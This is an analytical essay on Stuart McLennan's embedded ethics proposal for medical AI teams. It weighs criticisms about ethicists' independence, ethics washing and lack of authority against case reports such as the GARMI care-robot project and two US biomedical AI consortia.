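# Criticisms of Stuart McLennan's embedded ethics and the independence of ethicists in AI teams

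## What McLennan and his co-authors proposed

Embedded ethics is a proposal for a person trained in ethics, or in the social study of science, to join a team developing artificial intelligence (AI), above all AI for medicine. That person joins at the start of a project and takes part in the team's regular work, from planning and design through to testing and use. Stuart McLennan and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) proposed the idea in 2020 and developed it further in 2022. It is separate from Embedded EthiCS, the Harvard programme that brings philosophers into computer science courses, although Bleher and Braun (2023) noted in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice* that most writing about embedded ethics in AI concerns teaching of that kind.

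Much of the dispute over the proposal concerns the ethicist's independence, meaning their freedom to reach an unwelcome judgement and state it without risking their pay, post, access or standing. Independence has a financial side (who pays the ethicist), an organisational side (whom the ethicist answers to and who can end the arrangement) and a social side, since it is awkward to find fault with people one works beside every day. Co-optation occurs when an ethicist comes to serve the host project's goals instead of questioning them. An organisation engages in ethics washing when it signals a commitment to ethics without acting on it. Authority is the recognised power to decide, delay or veto, and someone who can only advise does not have it.

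### The problem behind the proposal

McLennan is Director of Research at TUM's Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine. He trained in philosophy, bioethics and health law, and his research covers patient safety, clinical trials and medical AI, according to TUM's *PD Dr. Stuart McLennan*. His co-authors have included the medical ethicist Alena Buyx, who chaired the German Ethics Council when the 2022 paper appeared. Developers were involved in the proposal from the start, as his co-authors also included the roboticist Sami Haddadin, a founder of the robotics company Franka Emika.

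McLennan, Fiske and colleagues first set out embedded ethics in *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (2020), a three-page paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They called for attention to social and ethical questions throughout development, in a "deeply integrated, collaborative and interdisciplinary way". In an interview with TUM, *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*, Buyx explained that ethicists would join the team from the start, attend its meetings regularly, and raise and analyse specific issues, as they had begun to do in a Munich project on robots for older people.

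In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) cited a review that had counted 84 sets of principles or guidelines for AI, many of them close to the traditional principles of medical ethics. A developer who reads that a system should be transparent and do no harm still has to work out what this requires of a training set or a robot arm. They thought many developers lacked the training to do so, and few trained ethicists work in technology companies. Ethics courses for engineers are welcome but not enough, because learning to apply principles well to real cases takes long study of its own. In medicine, ethics committees often first assess an application at the clinical trial, when developers have finished much of the design.

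Two years earlier, in *AI ethics is not a panacea* (2020), McLennan, Lee and colleagues had described a commercial algorithm that predicted which patients needed more comprehensive care. Its designers had left race out of the inputs to avoid bias. But they had trained the algorithm on health care costs as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients in the United States incur about $1,800 less in costs a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm therefore badly underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Choosing cost as the target was an early design decision, and an ethicist on the team might have questioned it, though McLennan and his colleagues did not make that claim. They doubted that a different stand-in would have produced fair outcomes, because the data come from an unequal health system, and concluded that "frameworks are never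 enough".

The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI development lacks four things that make principles workable in medicine: common aims and duties to the patient, a professional history with its own norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. McLennan and colleagues replied that this is less of a problem for medical AI, because an embedded ethicist can bring into the team the aims and values that clinicians already share. This is a reasonable answer on aims and history, but it does little to address accountability, since an engineer does not become answerable to a medical board by working with an ethicist.

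The Munich group made a related case in *Embedded Ethics Could Help Implement the Pipeline Model Framework*, a commentary on the "pipeline model" of Danton Char and colleagues. That model follows a machine learning application for health care from conception through development to implementation, and attaches evaluation and oversight tasks and ethical questions to each stage. Char and colleagues admitted that their model was incomplete, that it did not name who should do the work, and that ethical considerations still have to be weighed against each other once they are listed. Fiske, Tigard and colleagues proposed embedded ethicists as a remedy for all three limitations. They argued that an ethicist who watches the work as it happens can notice concerns that no list foresaw, and can help the team resolve trade-offs as well as identify them.

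Fiske and colleagues were confident that developers and ethicists should do the ethical analysis together at every step, but sharing that work doesn't settle who answers for the decision. For cases of serious dissent, they asked only for a transparent hierarchy, so that everyone knows who is responsible for the outcome, and did not say that the ethicist should share that responsibility.

### How an ethicist would work in a team

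The 2022 paper in *BMC Medical Ethics* contains the fullest account. Its stated aim is technology that benefits people and society and does no harm. The ethicist's role is to anticipate, identify and help address ethical issues at every phase. An "ethical issue" here means any uncertainty or disagreement, in the team, the literature or wider society, about what to do or how to understand an ethical concept. This broad definition covers whom a device will benefit, which harms a software change could prevent, bias in the training data, the effect of a robot's body on the people around it, and the replacement of human labour.

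McLennan and colleagues described the "gold standard" as having one or more ethicists as dedicated team members. Their model was Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering laboratory, where she attended lab meetings, co-authored papers and helped draft research protocols. Other writers have since used this arrangement as a reference point. *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026), on assistive technology for older adults, presents it as the "new ideal standard".

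Where a project cannot afford such a post, an ethicist from elsewhere may join the development meetings regularly, in person or online. McLennan and his co-authors rule out an ethicist on call, because a team that seeks help only when it notices a problem will miss the problems it doesn't notice, and seeking help after a scandal is too late. They therefore want a protocol at the outset that fixes how often, where and with whom the exchanges take place, and they want the team to review the arrangement from time to time. The protocol gives some support to the ethicist's independence by guaranteeing a place in the conversation, but it does not protect the ethicist from losing that place.

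McLennan and his co-authors want the ethicist to reason explicitly about what the team ought to do, not only describe what people think, both during and between meetings. They prescribe no particular moral theory, but they ask the ethicist to name the theoretical position in use, explain why it suits the project, and draw on earlier discussions of comparable cases. The ethicist usually gives the team a range of ethically defensible options to consider rather than a ruling.

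McLennan and his co-authors want ethicists to justify their positions "in terms of specific project goals", but also to ask what a device is for and to work without assuming that technology is the best answer to a social need. These demands are in tension, though a capable ethicist could meet both. Somebody who reads only the summary of guidance might take the project's goals as settled before the ethicist arrives.

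Ethicists need training in ethical analysis, which may come from philosophy, sociology, anthropology or science and technology studies. They also need a basic grasp of machine learning, of robotic design where it applies, and of the clinical field where the product will be used. Few people have all of this, so McLennan and his co-authors suggest internships and dual-training programmes, especially for junior researchers.

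### Decisions, disagreement and disclosure

The later criticism applies most strongly to a few short passages about power. McLennan and colleagues say a team must settle its decision-making structure at the beginning, and they allow two versions. In the first, final responsibility stays with the lead developer. They take this from clinical ethics, where the hospital ethicist advises and the treating clinician decides, so the ethicist has a right to be heard but no authority. In the second, the team shares decisions more horizontally, a possibility they trace to their 2020 comment. They do not choose between the two versions or say how large a share the ethicist would have in the second.

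McLennan and his co-authors note that medical AI attracts large investments and that, in a steep hierarchy, the people in charge may make vital decisions without proper ethical consideration or use the structure to shirk responsibility. People in the industry, by contrast, worry that ethics will stall development. As a safeguard, the authors propose that the team devise in advance a process for handling disagreements between developers and ethicists. They do not specify who would hear a disagreement, whether work would pause in the meantime, or what happens if the ethicist loses and still objects. Their nine-point summary of the guidance also omits this process. It covers the decision-making structure, but not who pays the ethicist or to whom the ethicist reports.

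Confidentiality further limits what embedded ethicists can do. They must respect trade secrets and intellectual property as other team members do, and McLennan and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with their wish for transparency. As a compromise, they propose a report, within the limits of those rules, that sets out the main ethical issues, the theoretical position and reasoning behind the chosen course, any relevant disagreements, and whatever remains unresolved. Such a report would be a real check if it were published with the disagreements included. But they do not say who decides what it may contain, and a company with a say over publication could remove the most useful parts. Four years after the first comment, Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues (2024) still held in *Embedded Ethics in Practice*, which McLennan and Buyx co-authored, that confidentiality was "of the utmost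 importance", arguing that partners who fear for their secrets will not talk openly.

The same concern for open talk led McLennan and his co-authors to write the most disputed sentence in the proposal, which states that embedded ethics "eschews efforts at governing technological development". They believe it has to do so if dialogue is to be open and collaboration real. They took care to distinguish their approach from responsible research and innovation, an earlier policy framework for steering research towards socially desirable ends through anticipation, reflection, inclusion and responsiveness. They share its wish to consider broad social effects early and to involve the people concerned, but object that, on several prominent accounts, the framework is mainly about governance.

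The reasoning is that engineers will show their doubts and half-finished work to a colleague more readily than to an inspector, and embedding is meant to give ethicists early access to that work. But the ethicist gives up the power to stop anything. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often developers change course when given only a good reason, an empirical question that the 2022 paper could not settle.

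Their other objection to responsible research and innovation is that one popular definition, by René von Schomberg, includes the acceptability of innovation and its "marketable products" among the aims. McLennan and colleagues find it "crucial" to keep ethical work separate from efforts to make a product more acceptable or easier to sell, because combining the two invites suspicions of ethics washing.

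### Problems the authors left open

The 2022 paper ends with a list of unresolved issues that includes several of the later objections. McLennan and his co-authors note that competition in development rewards speed and, in commercial settings, profit, so a team may ignore ethical considerations that conflict with commercial incentives. Citing Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, they warn that companies may absorb ethics into their existing faith in markets and technical fixes. They also acknowledge extreme differences in power, and give the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as an example. They accept that regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to keep the approach from becoming ethics washing.

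They had not settled how to pay for embedded ethicists either. They imagined public money for pilot projects in universities, expected some resistance from industry, and hoped that companies would pay once ethicists had proved their value to the development process and "to the bottom line". This is hard to reconcile with what they had written about markets a few pages earlier. If a firm hires an ethicist because scandals are expensive, that motive may not extend to preventing harms that are unlikely to come to light. Financial independence is probably the weakest part of the proposal, since McLennan and his co-authors name possible funders but no arrangement that would protect the ethicist from a funder's influence.

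The remaining gaps were training and the lack of clear standards of practice. The group has since done a good deal of work on standards. Willem and colleagues, who now call the approach "Embedded Ethics and Social Science", describe nine methods from their own projects, including interviews with team members, observation of daily work, workshops, and checks for bias in data. They advise teams to define the embedded researcher's role before work begins, and they recommend at least one full-time position for the whole project. They concede that many projects cannot afford this, particularly in poorer countries, and suggest that these embed a researcher only for selected phases. An ethicist can learn from their toolbox how to find an ethical problem and present it to engineers, but it contains no procedure for cases in which the engineers listen and then decline to act.

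## The arguments against embedding, and the replies

Few critics address McLennan's proposal by name, though Hannah Bleher and Matthias Braun of the University of Bonn do in *Reflections on Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. Most others had neuroscience laboratories, corporate ethics offices or big technology companies in mind, so their arguments apply only partly to a publicly funded medical project. Some of the frankest critics are embedded ethicists themselves. The critics worry that embedded ethicists depend on the people they assess, that companies use them for show, that they lack authority, and that nobody checks their judgement.

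### Dependence and co-optation

Embedded ethicists depend on their colleagues' goodwill to see unfinished work and get answers to naive questions, and it is easier to keep that goodwill by getting along than by objecting. They often depend on the project's funding as well. Writing in 2020 about ethics in neural engineering, Sara Goering and Eran Klein raised the worry that closeness brings pressure to get along, whereas separate funding permits a more critical stance. They argued for integration anyway.

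Earlier experience gives the worry some support. Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024), in *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice*, report that some social scientists who joined research teams came to see their relationship with the scientists as "deceptive", because they avoided raising problems openly. Others ended up in a "subordination-service" role, under pressure to produce what a grant required and to help commercialise the technology. Breuer and her co-authors, who include Buyx, still regard closeness as a strength. They describe trusting "peer-to-peer" relationships between researchers from different disciplines as a basis for learning from each other. Both views can be right, because trust gives the ethicist information but also makes it harder to use that information against a colleague.

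Hereth and Wexler, in *Adapting Embedded Neuroethics for Private Neurotechnology Industry*, rate an ethicist's independence as high, medium or low, and separately rate influence as that of an authority, a peer or a subordinate. They see an embedded ethicist as typically "more like a collaborative peer" than a highly independent authority. They were laying the groundwork for embedding ethicists in neurotechnology companies, so they did not mean this as a criticism. But it implies that embedding gives up some independence in the hope of gaining influence, and an ethicist who never gains that influence has given up independence for nothing.

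An ethicist who does gain influence may face a different problem. In *The AI Ethicist's Dirty Hands Problem* (Communications of the ACM), Sætra, Coeckelbergh and Danaher consider whether ethicists who object to what large technology companies do should work with them. Ethicists inside a company can try to persuade the people who are able to change it. But their presence may also make the company look better and make them complicit in what they criticise. They may come to spend their time on minor problems and technical details, because the company's way of thinking limits what seems possible. Ethicists who stay outside keep their credibility but risk being ignored as cranks. Sætra and his co-authors favour combining both strategies with stronger government regulation.

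They want to fundamentally change an entire economic system. An ethicist who thinks a hospital's diagnostic tool is worth building does not get dirty hands by helping to build it well. The dilemma arises when an embedded ethicist comes to doubt that the tool should exist. Sætra and his co-authors suggest that ethicists imagine reporting a harmful effect of their host's work, first internally and then in public, and ask whether they would meet resistance, inaction or sanctions. Embedded ethicists could usefully do this before they sign anything, especially as the 2022 proposal binds them to confidentiality.

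McLennan and his co-authors anticipated some of this. They told ethicists not to assume that technology is the best answer to a social need. That is good advice, but an ethicist under pressure has more need of protection. Bak, Hartman and colleagues (2025), again including Buyx, are more candid in *Ethical Design of Data-Driven Decision Support Tools for Improving Cancer Care*. They work as embedded ethicists in 4D PICTURE, a European project developing tools to help patients with breast cancer, prostate cancer or melanoma choose between treatments. They write that the embedded ethicist "may not be fully independent" and that someone so close to the research may neglect more fundamental questions, such as the growing influence of big technology companies on health care. They propose that an external ethicist check the embedded ethicists' analysis in future projects.

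Bak and her colleagues widened the agenda despite their closeness to the team. They raised the environmental impact of storing and analysing data, which was not in the original plan, and asked every group in the project to present how it would deal with sustainability. This is to their credit, although asking colleagues for a presentation is much easier than asking them to abandon a model.

The financial problem is the easiest to reduce, because somebody other than the host can pay. Hereth and Wexler's planned pilot in neurotechnology had a grant from the Dana Foundation, so embedding and separate funding are compatible. By contrast, an embedded ethicist writing in The Transmitter (*Every neuroscience lab needs an ethicist*) suggests including ethics in the scientists' own grants from the start. This would bring ethicists in early and ease the shortage of money, but it could leave the lead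 scientist in control of the ethicists' budget. Outside money would not remove the social pressure. The external check is the best answer to that problem from anyone in the Munich group's circle, but so far it is only a suggestion.

### Ethics washing

A company can hire an ethicist and advertise the fact without changing how it operates. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, ask how an outsider could tell if this is happening. They judge organisations by their actions, because outsiders can't observe intentions, and they argue that an ethics office without power is only symbolic.

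This account of power comes from a 1971 theory by the organisation researcher David Hickson and colleagues. In the theory, an office has some power if it meets three conditions to some degree, and more power the more fully it meets them. It must cope effectively with uncertainty that matters to the organisation, such as how regulators or users will respond to a new system. It must be hard to replace. It must also be central, meaning that its work connects with the work of other units and that the organisation's main activity would quickly suffer if the office stopped working.

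An embedded ethicist could help a team cope with uncertainty, and people who understand ethics and machine learning and also get on with engineers are hard to replace. Centrality is harder to achieve. Biddle and colleagues count embedding ethicists in development teams as one way to connect an ethics office with the rest of the organisation, but an ethicist can attend every meeting without the project depending on them. Most teams could probably go on building their product if the ethicist left.

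The test may be too strict for a single adviser. Biddle and colleagues start from a broader definition of power, as the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise have done. By that definition, an ethicist who persuades a team to collect better data has exercised power, even if the team would not miss the ethicist afterwards. They accept that a powerless office might do some good, and that having one does not prove that an organisation is ethics washing. Still, their demand makes sense for a company that advertises its ethicists as a safeguard, because the public then relies on those ethicists being able to prevent harm.

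Greater authority would not make up for a lack of independence either. Biddle and colleagues describe a powerful ethics office that insists on informed consent from research subjects but also covers up misconduct that would seriously harm the organisation. Such an office is co-opted even though it is not merely symbolic, and an embedded ethicist with a veto could be co-opted in the same way. They also list questions for outsiders to put to an organisation, including whether the ethics office has ever refused to approve a project, whether its members can be fired, and whether employees may freely criticise the organisation. Outsiders could reasonably ask the same questions of a university or company that advertises an embedded ethicist.

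McLennan and his co-authors gave two replies to the charge of washing in 2022, before Biddle and colleagues wrote. One was outside enforcement, for which they suggested borrowing "ethics seals", certificates and compliance programmes from other industries. They insisted that embedded ethics must not become a new form of industry self-regulation. Biddle and colleagues' analysis helps to explain why enforcement could work. They think an ethics office is likely to gain power when customers, governments or influential people within the organisation demand ethical conduct, because the organisation then needs the office's help. This reply is sound, but it implies that embedding can't prevent washing by itself. The effectiveness of the seals would also depend heavily on who awarded them, which McLennan and his co-authors did not discuss, and a voluntary seal with low standards would add to the washing.

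Their other reply, that ethical work should be kept apart from efforts to make products acceptable or marketable, has held up less well. Tigard, a co-author of the 2022 paper, recommends embedded ethics to companies as a "competitive business advantage" in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (2025), an article that followed a workshop on embedded ethicists held at Northeastern University in June 2025. Tigard writes that embedded ethics leads to products people are more likely to adopt, helps companies avoid redesigns and user backlash, and offers guidance that "doesn't so much constrain" as fit within existing workflows.

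One can believe that ethical products sell better without making sales the purpose of ethics, and Tigard was writing for readers who have to justify a budget. But ethics and sales can conflict in practice. Bak and colleagues describe a laboratory that developed care robots and found that health care workers accepted them more readily when the design reproduced gender stereotypes, such as a more modest tone of voice for a robot that people took to be female. An ethicist whose employer expects a commercial advantage would find it harder to object to that voice. Tigard's article doesn't refute the 2022 reply, but it makes the reply less convincing as a description of how the group's members now present their work to industry.

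### Advice without authority

Embedding an ethicist makes responsibility look shared without changing who has the power to decide. Suppose an ethicist warns that a diagnostic tool rests on too little data from an ethnic minority, and the lead developer releases it anyway. The ethicist could not have stopped the release, but patients may assume that an ethicist approved it, and the engineers may feel that ethics was somebody else's job. Readers also disagree about who is responsible for the ethical analysis. Fiske and colleagues wanted developers and ethicists to do it together, but Bleher and Braun read them as holding the ethicists responsible for it.

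The Munich group replies that having authority would spoil ethicists' conversations with developers. Tigard recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you – we just want to help." He also quotes *Embedded Ethics and the "Soft Impacts" of Technology*, a 2024 paper he wrote with McLennan, Buyx and others, which gives the aim as "a keen sensitivity in developers themselves". On this view, a veto matters less once developers can recognise ethical problems and think them through. One workshop participant said that when companies leave ethics to separate specialists, everybody else has an excuse to ignore it. Bak and colleagues likewise call ethics a shared responsibility and say that embedded ethicists can't be solely responsible for judging the research.

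This is a fair answer when developers have overlooked or misunderstood a problem, which may well be most cases. It does not help when they understand the problem but have a deadline. Under the 2022 proposal, the lead developer may then make the final decision, by analogy with the treating clinician. The analogy overstates the developer's accountability, because a developer usually has no licence to lose and may answer mainly to an employer or a funder.

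Bak and colleagues recommend that project leaders promote psychological safety, meaning that people can raise doubts and admit mistakes without fear of punishment or humiliation. This would make it safer for ethicists and junior engineers to object, but their objections may still change nothing. The report on disagreements proposed in the 2022 paper could correct the false impression of approval, though probably too late to affect the decision. A right to appeal to someone outside the team could work sooner without turning the ethicist into an inspector.

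### Unchecked judgement

Bleher and Braun are equally concerned about whether embedded ethicists have influence and how they might use it. They compare how several approaches to AI ethics bring theory into practice, and conclude that embedded ethics does so "qua persona", through the person of the ethicist, a trained professional who joins the team and makes professional judgements. But they argue that the Munich group specifies neither a method of ethical reflection nor criteria for ethical decisions, so much depends on who the ethicist is.

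They argue that, as a result, the ethicist's biases may enter the project unnoticed. Two ethicists may also judge structurally similar cases differently and for different reasons, which could weaken public trust in the approach. Ethicists may use their position to manipulate the team's reflection, or may go unheard, particularly in companies that put profit first. A lack of agreed criteria contributes to both problems, because it leaves the team little basis for challenging a bad judgement by the ethicist and the ethicist little basis for insisting on a good one. McLennan's group had itself asked how to judge whether embedded ethicists had done a good job, and had proposed developing measures of quality.

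The 2022 paper came out over a year before this criticism and partly answers it, because under its guidance ethicists should state and justify the theory they use. Bleher and Braun's statement that ethical judgements in this approach "remain without justification" is too strong, since an ethicist who follows the guidance gives reasons that others can criticise.

The charge of inconsistency is harder to answer. One ethicist might openly favour the option with the best overall results for patients, and another might openly refuse to let any group of patients bear a higher risk of error for the benefit of the rest. Both would satisfy the 2022 guidance, yet they could give a team opposite advice about the same model. Over time, the requirement to consult earlier discussions might push similar cases towards similar answers, much as precedent does in law. That would require ethicists to publish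 many cases in detail, including the disputed ones, which confidentiality will often prevent.

Bleher and Braun's remedy has limits too. They want ethicists to reflect on shared principles and to use background theories that explain which principle should prevail when two conflict. Yet they criticise other approaches to AI ethics for relying on principles without saying how to rank them, and philosophers do not agree on a theory for ranking them. Any method will still depend partly on personal judgement, but a project can make that judgement easier for other people to examine.

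They also ask ethicists to consider governance, meaning the legal, political and social conditions surrounding a project, partly because this helps to reveal who holds power. McLennan and his co-authors had renounced efforts to govern technology. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, since an ethicist can analyse how power works in a project without claiming any, and the 2022 paper itself discusses power at some length.

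McLennan and his co-authors do not appear to have published a point-by-point reply to Bleher and Braun. Four months after the critique, Tigard, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Toward best practices in embedded ethics*, offered a "working taxonomy of best practices" based on their robotics project in Munich. (This is Maximilian Braun, not the critic Matthias Braun.) They present it as guidance on how ethicists, social scientists and engineers can work together, not as an answer to critics. Common working practices may make ethicists' conduct more uniform, but they do not settle which of two competing claims should take priority. McLennan also sat on a panel about ethics in the neurotechnology industry in April 2025. In the programme, the International Neuroethics Society (2025) calls embedded ethics promising but says that it "faces novel challenges in an industry setting". The programme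 does not record McLennan's remarks.

Bak and colleagues come closest to a concession, though they do not cite Bleher and Braun. They identified 13 ethical challenges in the cancer project by alternating between the literature and conversations with its researchers, and they admit that their own preferences and knowledge influenced the choice. As a safeguard, they presented the results to the whole consortium in 2023 and asked whether they had missed anything. This was a sensible way to catch factual mistakes and gaps, but the consortium's members were checking the ethicists' judgement of their own work and had little reason to ask for a harsher list.

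## What case reports and interview studies show

Most published accounts of embedded ethics in practice come from people who did the embedding. In the most detailed account, published in 2024, Breuer and colleagues describe their work on Responsible Robotics. In this project, ethicists, social scientists and legal scholars worked from 2020 to 2024 with the makers of GARMI, a humanoid robot for helping older people with everyday tasks, rehabilitation and remote medical examinations. The Geriatronics initiative, which the Munich Institute of Robotics and Machine Intelligence (MIRMI) at TUM had launched in 2018, hosted the collaboration.

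The embedded team had better conditions than most. Its four partner institutions each supplied one or two researchers, whereas many projects have a single ethicist, and the team attended the engineers' planning meetings over several years. But it arrived two years after the initiative began, when the engineers were already working on their first prototype. By 2020 it was late to ask whether the robot was needed at all, a question the 2022 proposal would have an ethicist raise.

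### What the embedded team changed

The team's sharpest criticism was of how the engineers consulted nurses. Robotics researchers showed videos of their work at a nursing school and to staff of a local care provider, told them they had nothing to fear from the robot, and had them operate a robot arm in a simulated examination. The engineers said they wanted feedback, but Breuer and her co-authors concluded that the main aim was "acceptance", meaning future users' willingness to use the robot. They argued that such sessions leave nurses in a passive role and teach engineers little about nursing. They published this criticism in 2023, while the project was still running, which is some evidence that they had not been co-opted.

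As an alternative, they also held a workshop in which three robotics researchers and three nursing experts built Lego models and discussed the values that should guide care robots. According to Willem and colleagues, the participants drew up a shared framework for responsible research, which helped reorient the project. Breuer and her co-authors more cautiously call these efforts "modest in scale". Neither group traces a particular change in GARMI to the workshop.

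The concern with acceptance seems to have continued after the criticism. TUM reported that Sami Haddadin, head of the initiative's research centre and a co-author of the embedded ethics proposal, said at the centre's opening that contact with local people would ensure "that people's initial fears are properly addressed from the start". When TUM presented a new GARMI in January 2026, Schmitz (2026), of its communications office, wrote that the design of the arms "reduces any hesitancy about physical contact". Making a robot less frightening is not wrong, and press releases are poor evidence of how engineers talk to nurses. Still, nothing in them suggests that the embedded team changed how the initiative presents itself to future users.

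The team later ran focus groups with health care workers and members of the public to inform GARMI's design. Members of the public kept straying from the prepared scenarios to superintelligence or robots replacing nurses entirely. Breuer and her co-authors considered both subjects outside the scope of a study on assistance robots, but the social scientists among them found the digressions interesting as evidence of what the media lead people to imagine.

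The replacement of nurses is more relevant to GARMI than superintelligence is. MIRMI's *Geriatronics* presents service robots as a response to a shortage of care workers, and the 2022 proposal lists the replacement of human labour among the issues an embedded ethicist should consider. The host's view of the problem probably narrowed the ethical inquiry. Breuer and her co-authors acknowledge that they stayed within that view, but they don't treat this as a loss of independence.

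The most tangible result was a data recorder, described in *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics* (Skerlj, Braun and colleagues, 2023). The legal scholars stressed that people would need to establish who was accountable if GARMI hurt somebody, and the engineers proposed storing data that investigators could use to reconstruct the incident. After the focus groups, the team decided that nurses, older users and other non-experts should also be able to understand the record, and added a tool that displays the events visually.

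*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) repeats an earlier proposal to fit every robot with the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, so engineers working alone might well have built one. The embedded team's distinctive contribution was more likely its demand that lay people be able to read it. Without that, an injured patient might have to rely on the manufacturer's explanation of the accident. But a recorder mainly helps after the harm is done, and Breuer and her co-authors do not report that anyone had to give up a feature or a deadline to include the recorder.

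*Pragmatic auditing* (2024) describes a separate trial audit of GARMI's vision module, which analyses the patient's face during rehabilitation exercises and stops the exercise if it detects pain. The auditors called for the developers to specify precisely how they managed data and models, and to show explicitly that the module complied with European data protection law. GARMI was still a research product, so such gaps are not surprising, but they remained even with ethicists and lawyers nearby. Under societal well-being, the auditors correctly noted that the wider project already included ethical, social and legal studies, but the existence of these studies does not show that they improved the robot.

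Breuer and her co-authors report that the collaboration improved the initiative's decisions about how to design studies and involve users. They saw the largest effects among the robotics researchers who belonged to the embedded team, and they report "tentative" evidence that training in another field's methods made people more attentive. Haddadin, the head of the host, is one of the paper's eleven authors, so he helped to write the account of how well the embedding had gone. Nobody compared GARMI with a similar robot built without an embedded team. Breuer and her co-authors cite earlier complaints of a "certain silence in the literature about clear effects and outcomes", but a self-report like theirs can add little evidence of either.

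### How independent the team was

Breuer and her co-authors describe themselves as "relatively independent" because they did not rely on the host for funding. The Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) funded the project and gave each participating chair an equal share separately. The roboticists therefore could not cut off the ethicists' money, a protection the 2022 proposal does not provide.

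The project was less independent of its host organisationally than its separate funding suggests. MIRMI was one of the four institutions that jointly led Responsible Robotics, so the host helped to run the project that was studying it. The grant also paid two of the host's robotics researchers, who were full members of the embedded team and acted as go-betweens. MIRMI lists Responsible Robotics among the initiative's own finished projects. None of this shows that anyone suppressed a finding, and the go-betweens probably made it easier for the ethicists to understand the work.

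The paper's funding statement also lists LongLeif GaPa, a non-profit company that administers Leifheit Foundation money for the municipality of Garmisch-Partenkirchen, where the initiative has its research centre. According to TUM, LongLeif helped fund the centre from its opening, and the company's managing director wanted the town to become a "model town for the use of intelligent robot assistant systems". MIRMI's *A lighthouse project thanks to the support of many* also lists LongLeif as a financial supporter of the initiative. LongLeif therefore had a declared interest in the success of care robots and supported both the host and work behind the paper.

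LongLeif did not necessarily pay the ethicists. Several co-authors were roboticists from the host, and the funding statement may refer to their funding. It does not specify which authors received which money. MIRMI's sponsor list also includes bidt, but that could be the Responsible Robotics grant under another heading. The claim of financial independence therefore stands, though the authors could easily clarify who funded whom.

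The social side is the hardest to judge from outside. Breuer and her co-authors recall doctoral students from different fields commiserating over their theses and celebrating one another's successes. Such friendships can make criticism awkward. The joint work also took considerable time and counted for little towards a doctorate in the students' own subjects, which gave them a reason to hold back from it. An ethicist whose career depends on another department has some freedom from the host team but less time to spend with it.

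### Evidence from seven projects

The toolbox paper by Willem and colleagues draws on seven projects since 2019, including Responsible Robotics. The others concerned diagnosis from medical images, genetic risk scores, brain technology, biomarkers for skin disease, and an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals. The paper recommends nine methods, including focus groups and interviews with people outside the project, such as patient representatives.

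Some embedded ethics projects produced specific results. Embedded researchers who observed neuroscientists and their patients noticed that nobody had a clear plan for brain implants after a clinical trial ended, and worked out who should help write one. In the project on moral dilemmas, the team made sure that the algorithm accounted for quality of life after treatment as well as life expectancy. In the project on dermatology and radiology, workshops led the developers to publish a summary of their model's intended uses and limitations for later users.

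These are useful contributions, and an ethicist who arrived at the end would probably have made fewer of them. But Willem and her co-authors selected methods that had "proven helpful" to them, and they don't report how often developers rejected advice or which methods failed. That is hardly a fault in a guide for practitioners, but a funder can't use the paper to judge how often embedding works.

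The projects also differed in ways that affect independence. In the projects on genetic risk scores and skin-disease biomarkers, ethics was a work package inside the consortium, under the same grant as the science. The European Union and the pharmaceutical industry's federation both supported the European partnership that funded the biomarker project. In the project on moral dilemmas, an ethicist, a doctor and two software engineers built the algorithm together. That made the ethicist a co-developer, so somebody else should assess the result.

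Willem and her co-authors recommend at least one full-time researcher. The best-documented case, Responsible Robotics, had a whole team, so it provides little evidence of what one researcher could achieve alone. A lone ethicist would have to divide the working week between research, meetings and requests for quick advice.

### Ethics teams in two US consortia

Embedded researchers in other fields have often described worse experiences. Breuer and colleagues cite Ana Viseu, who had experience of nanotechnology research. In 2015, Viseu objected that embedded social scientists were left to care for a technology without any meaningful part in the research, and that this devalued their expertise. Researchers studying ethics and society within the Human Brain Project, a large neuroscience programme, found it hard to build trust with their technical colleagues and influence the project's direction.

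A study published in 2026 examined two large US consortia working on AI for biomedicine whose funders had made ethics a condition of the grant. It drew on funding documents and interviews with 17 people, including ethicists, computer scientists and an official of a funding agency. The agencies had asked for "ethical and trustworthy AI" and ethically sourced data, but one ethicist said that nobody knew what ethical sourcing meant. Some data scientists took ethics to mean removing bias from an algorithm, while ethicists also wanted to ask who had a say in collecting the data and whom the results might harm.

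The researchers coined the term "widgetization" for the way the consortia handled ethics. Leaders treated it as a separate component that they could call on when they wanted it, instead of involving ethicists in the design of the research. Ethics teams held office hours, organised seminars and drafted legal documents. One ethicist recalled that the people who came to office hours mostly asked technical questions and rarely ethical ones. One agency treated whole teams as interchangeable, replacing some ethics teams that scored poorly in grant reviews with better-scoring teams from proposals it had not funded. The new teams inherited goals that others had set and joined scientists who had not chosen to work with them.

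Money for ethics often came late. One team planned a community council to advise on data collection but had no budget for it until a year later, when collection had already begun. Funding agencies also put pressure on principal investigators, the scientists who led the projects, by tying continued funding to data targets. One principal investigator had promised the agency completely open data and therefore refused to consider smart contracts or similar tools. Colleagues complained that this was not interdisciplinary, but the decision stood because the investigator's university held the main award and theirs were subcontractors.

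These cases suggest that outside money is not enough to protect an ethicist. The agencies were outside funders, but the money and the decisions went through the lead institution, and one agency could remove an ethics team. Public funding also carries political risk. In 2025 the Trump administration terminated grants on health equity and workforce diversity, including some for AI ethics. The bidt arrangement looks better because each discipline had its own share of the money.

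A defender of McLennan's proposal could reply that this was not embedded ethics. The researchers largely agree, and McLennan and his co-authors had already ruled out having an ethicist on call. But if every failure is blamed on insufficient embedding, no evidence could count against the approach. When funders require ethics in many projects at once, they may usually get something like these consortia.

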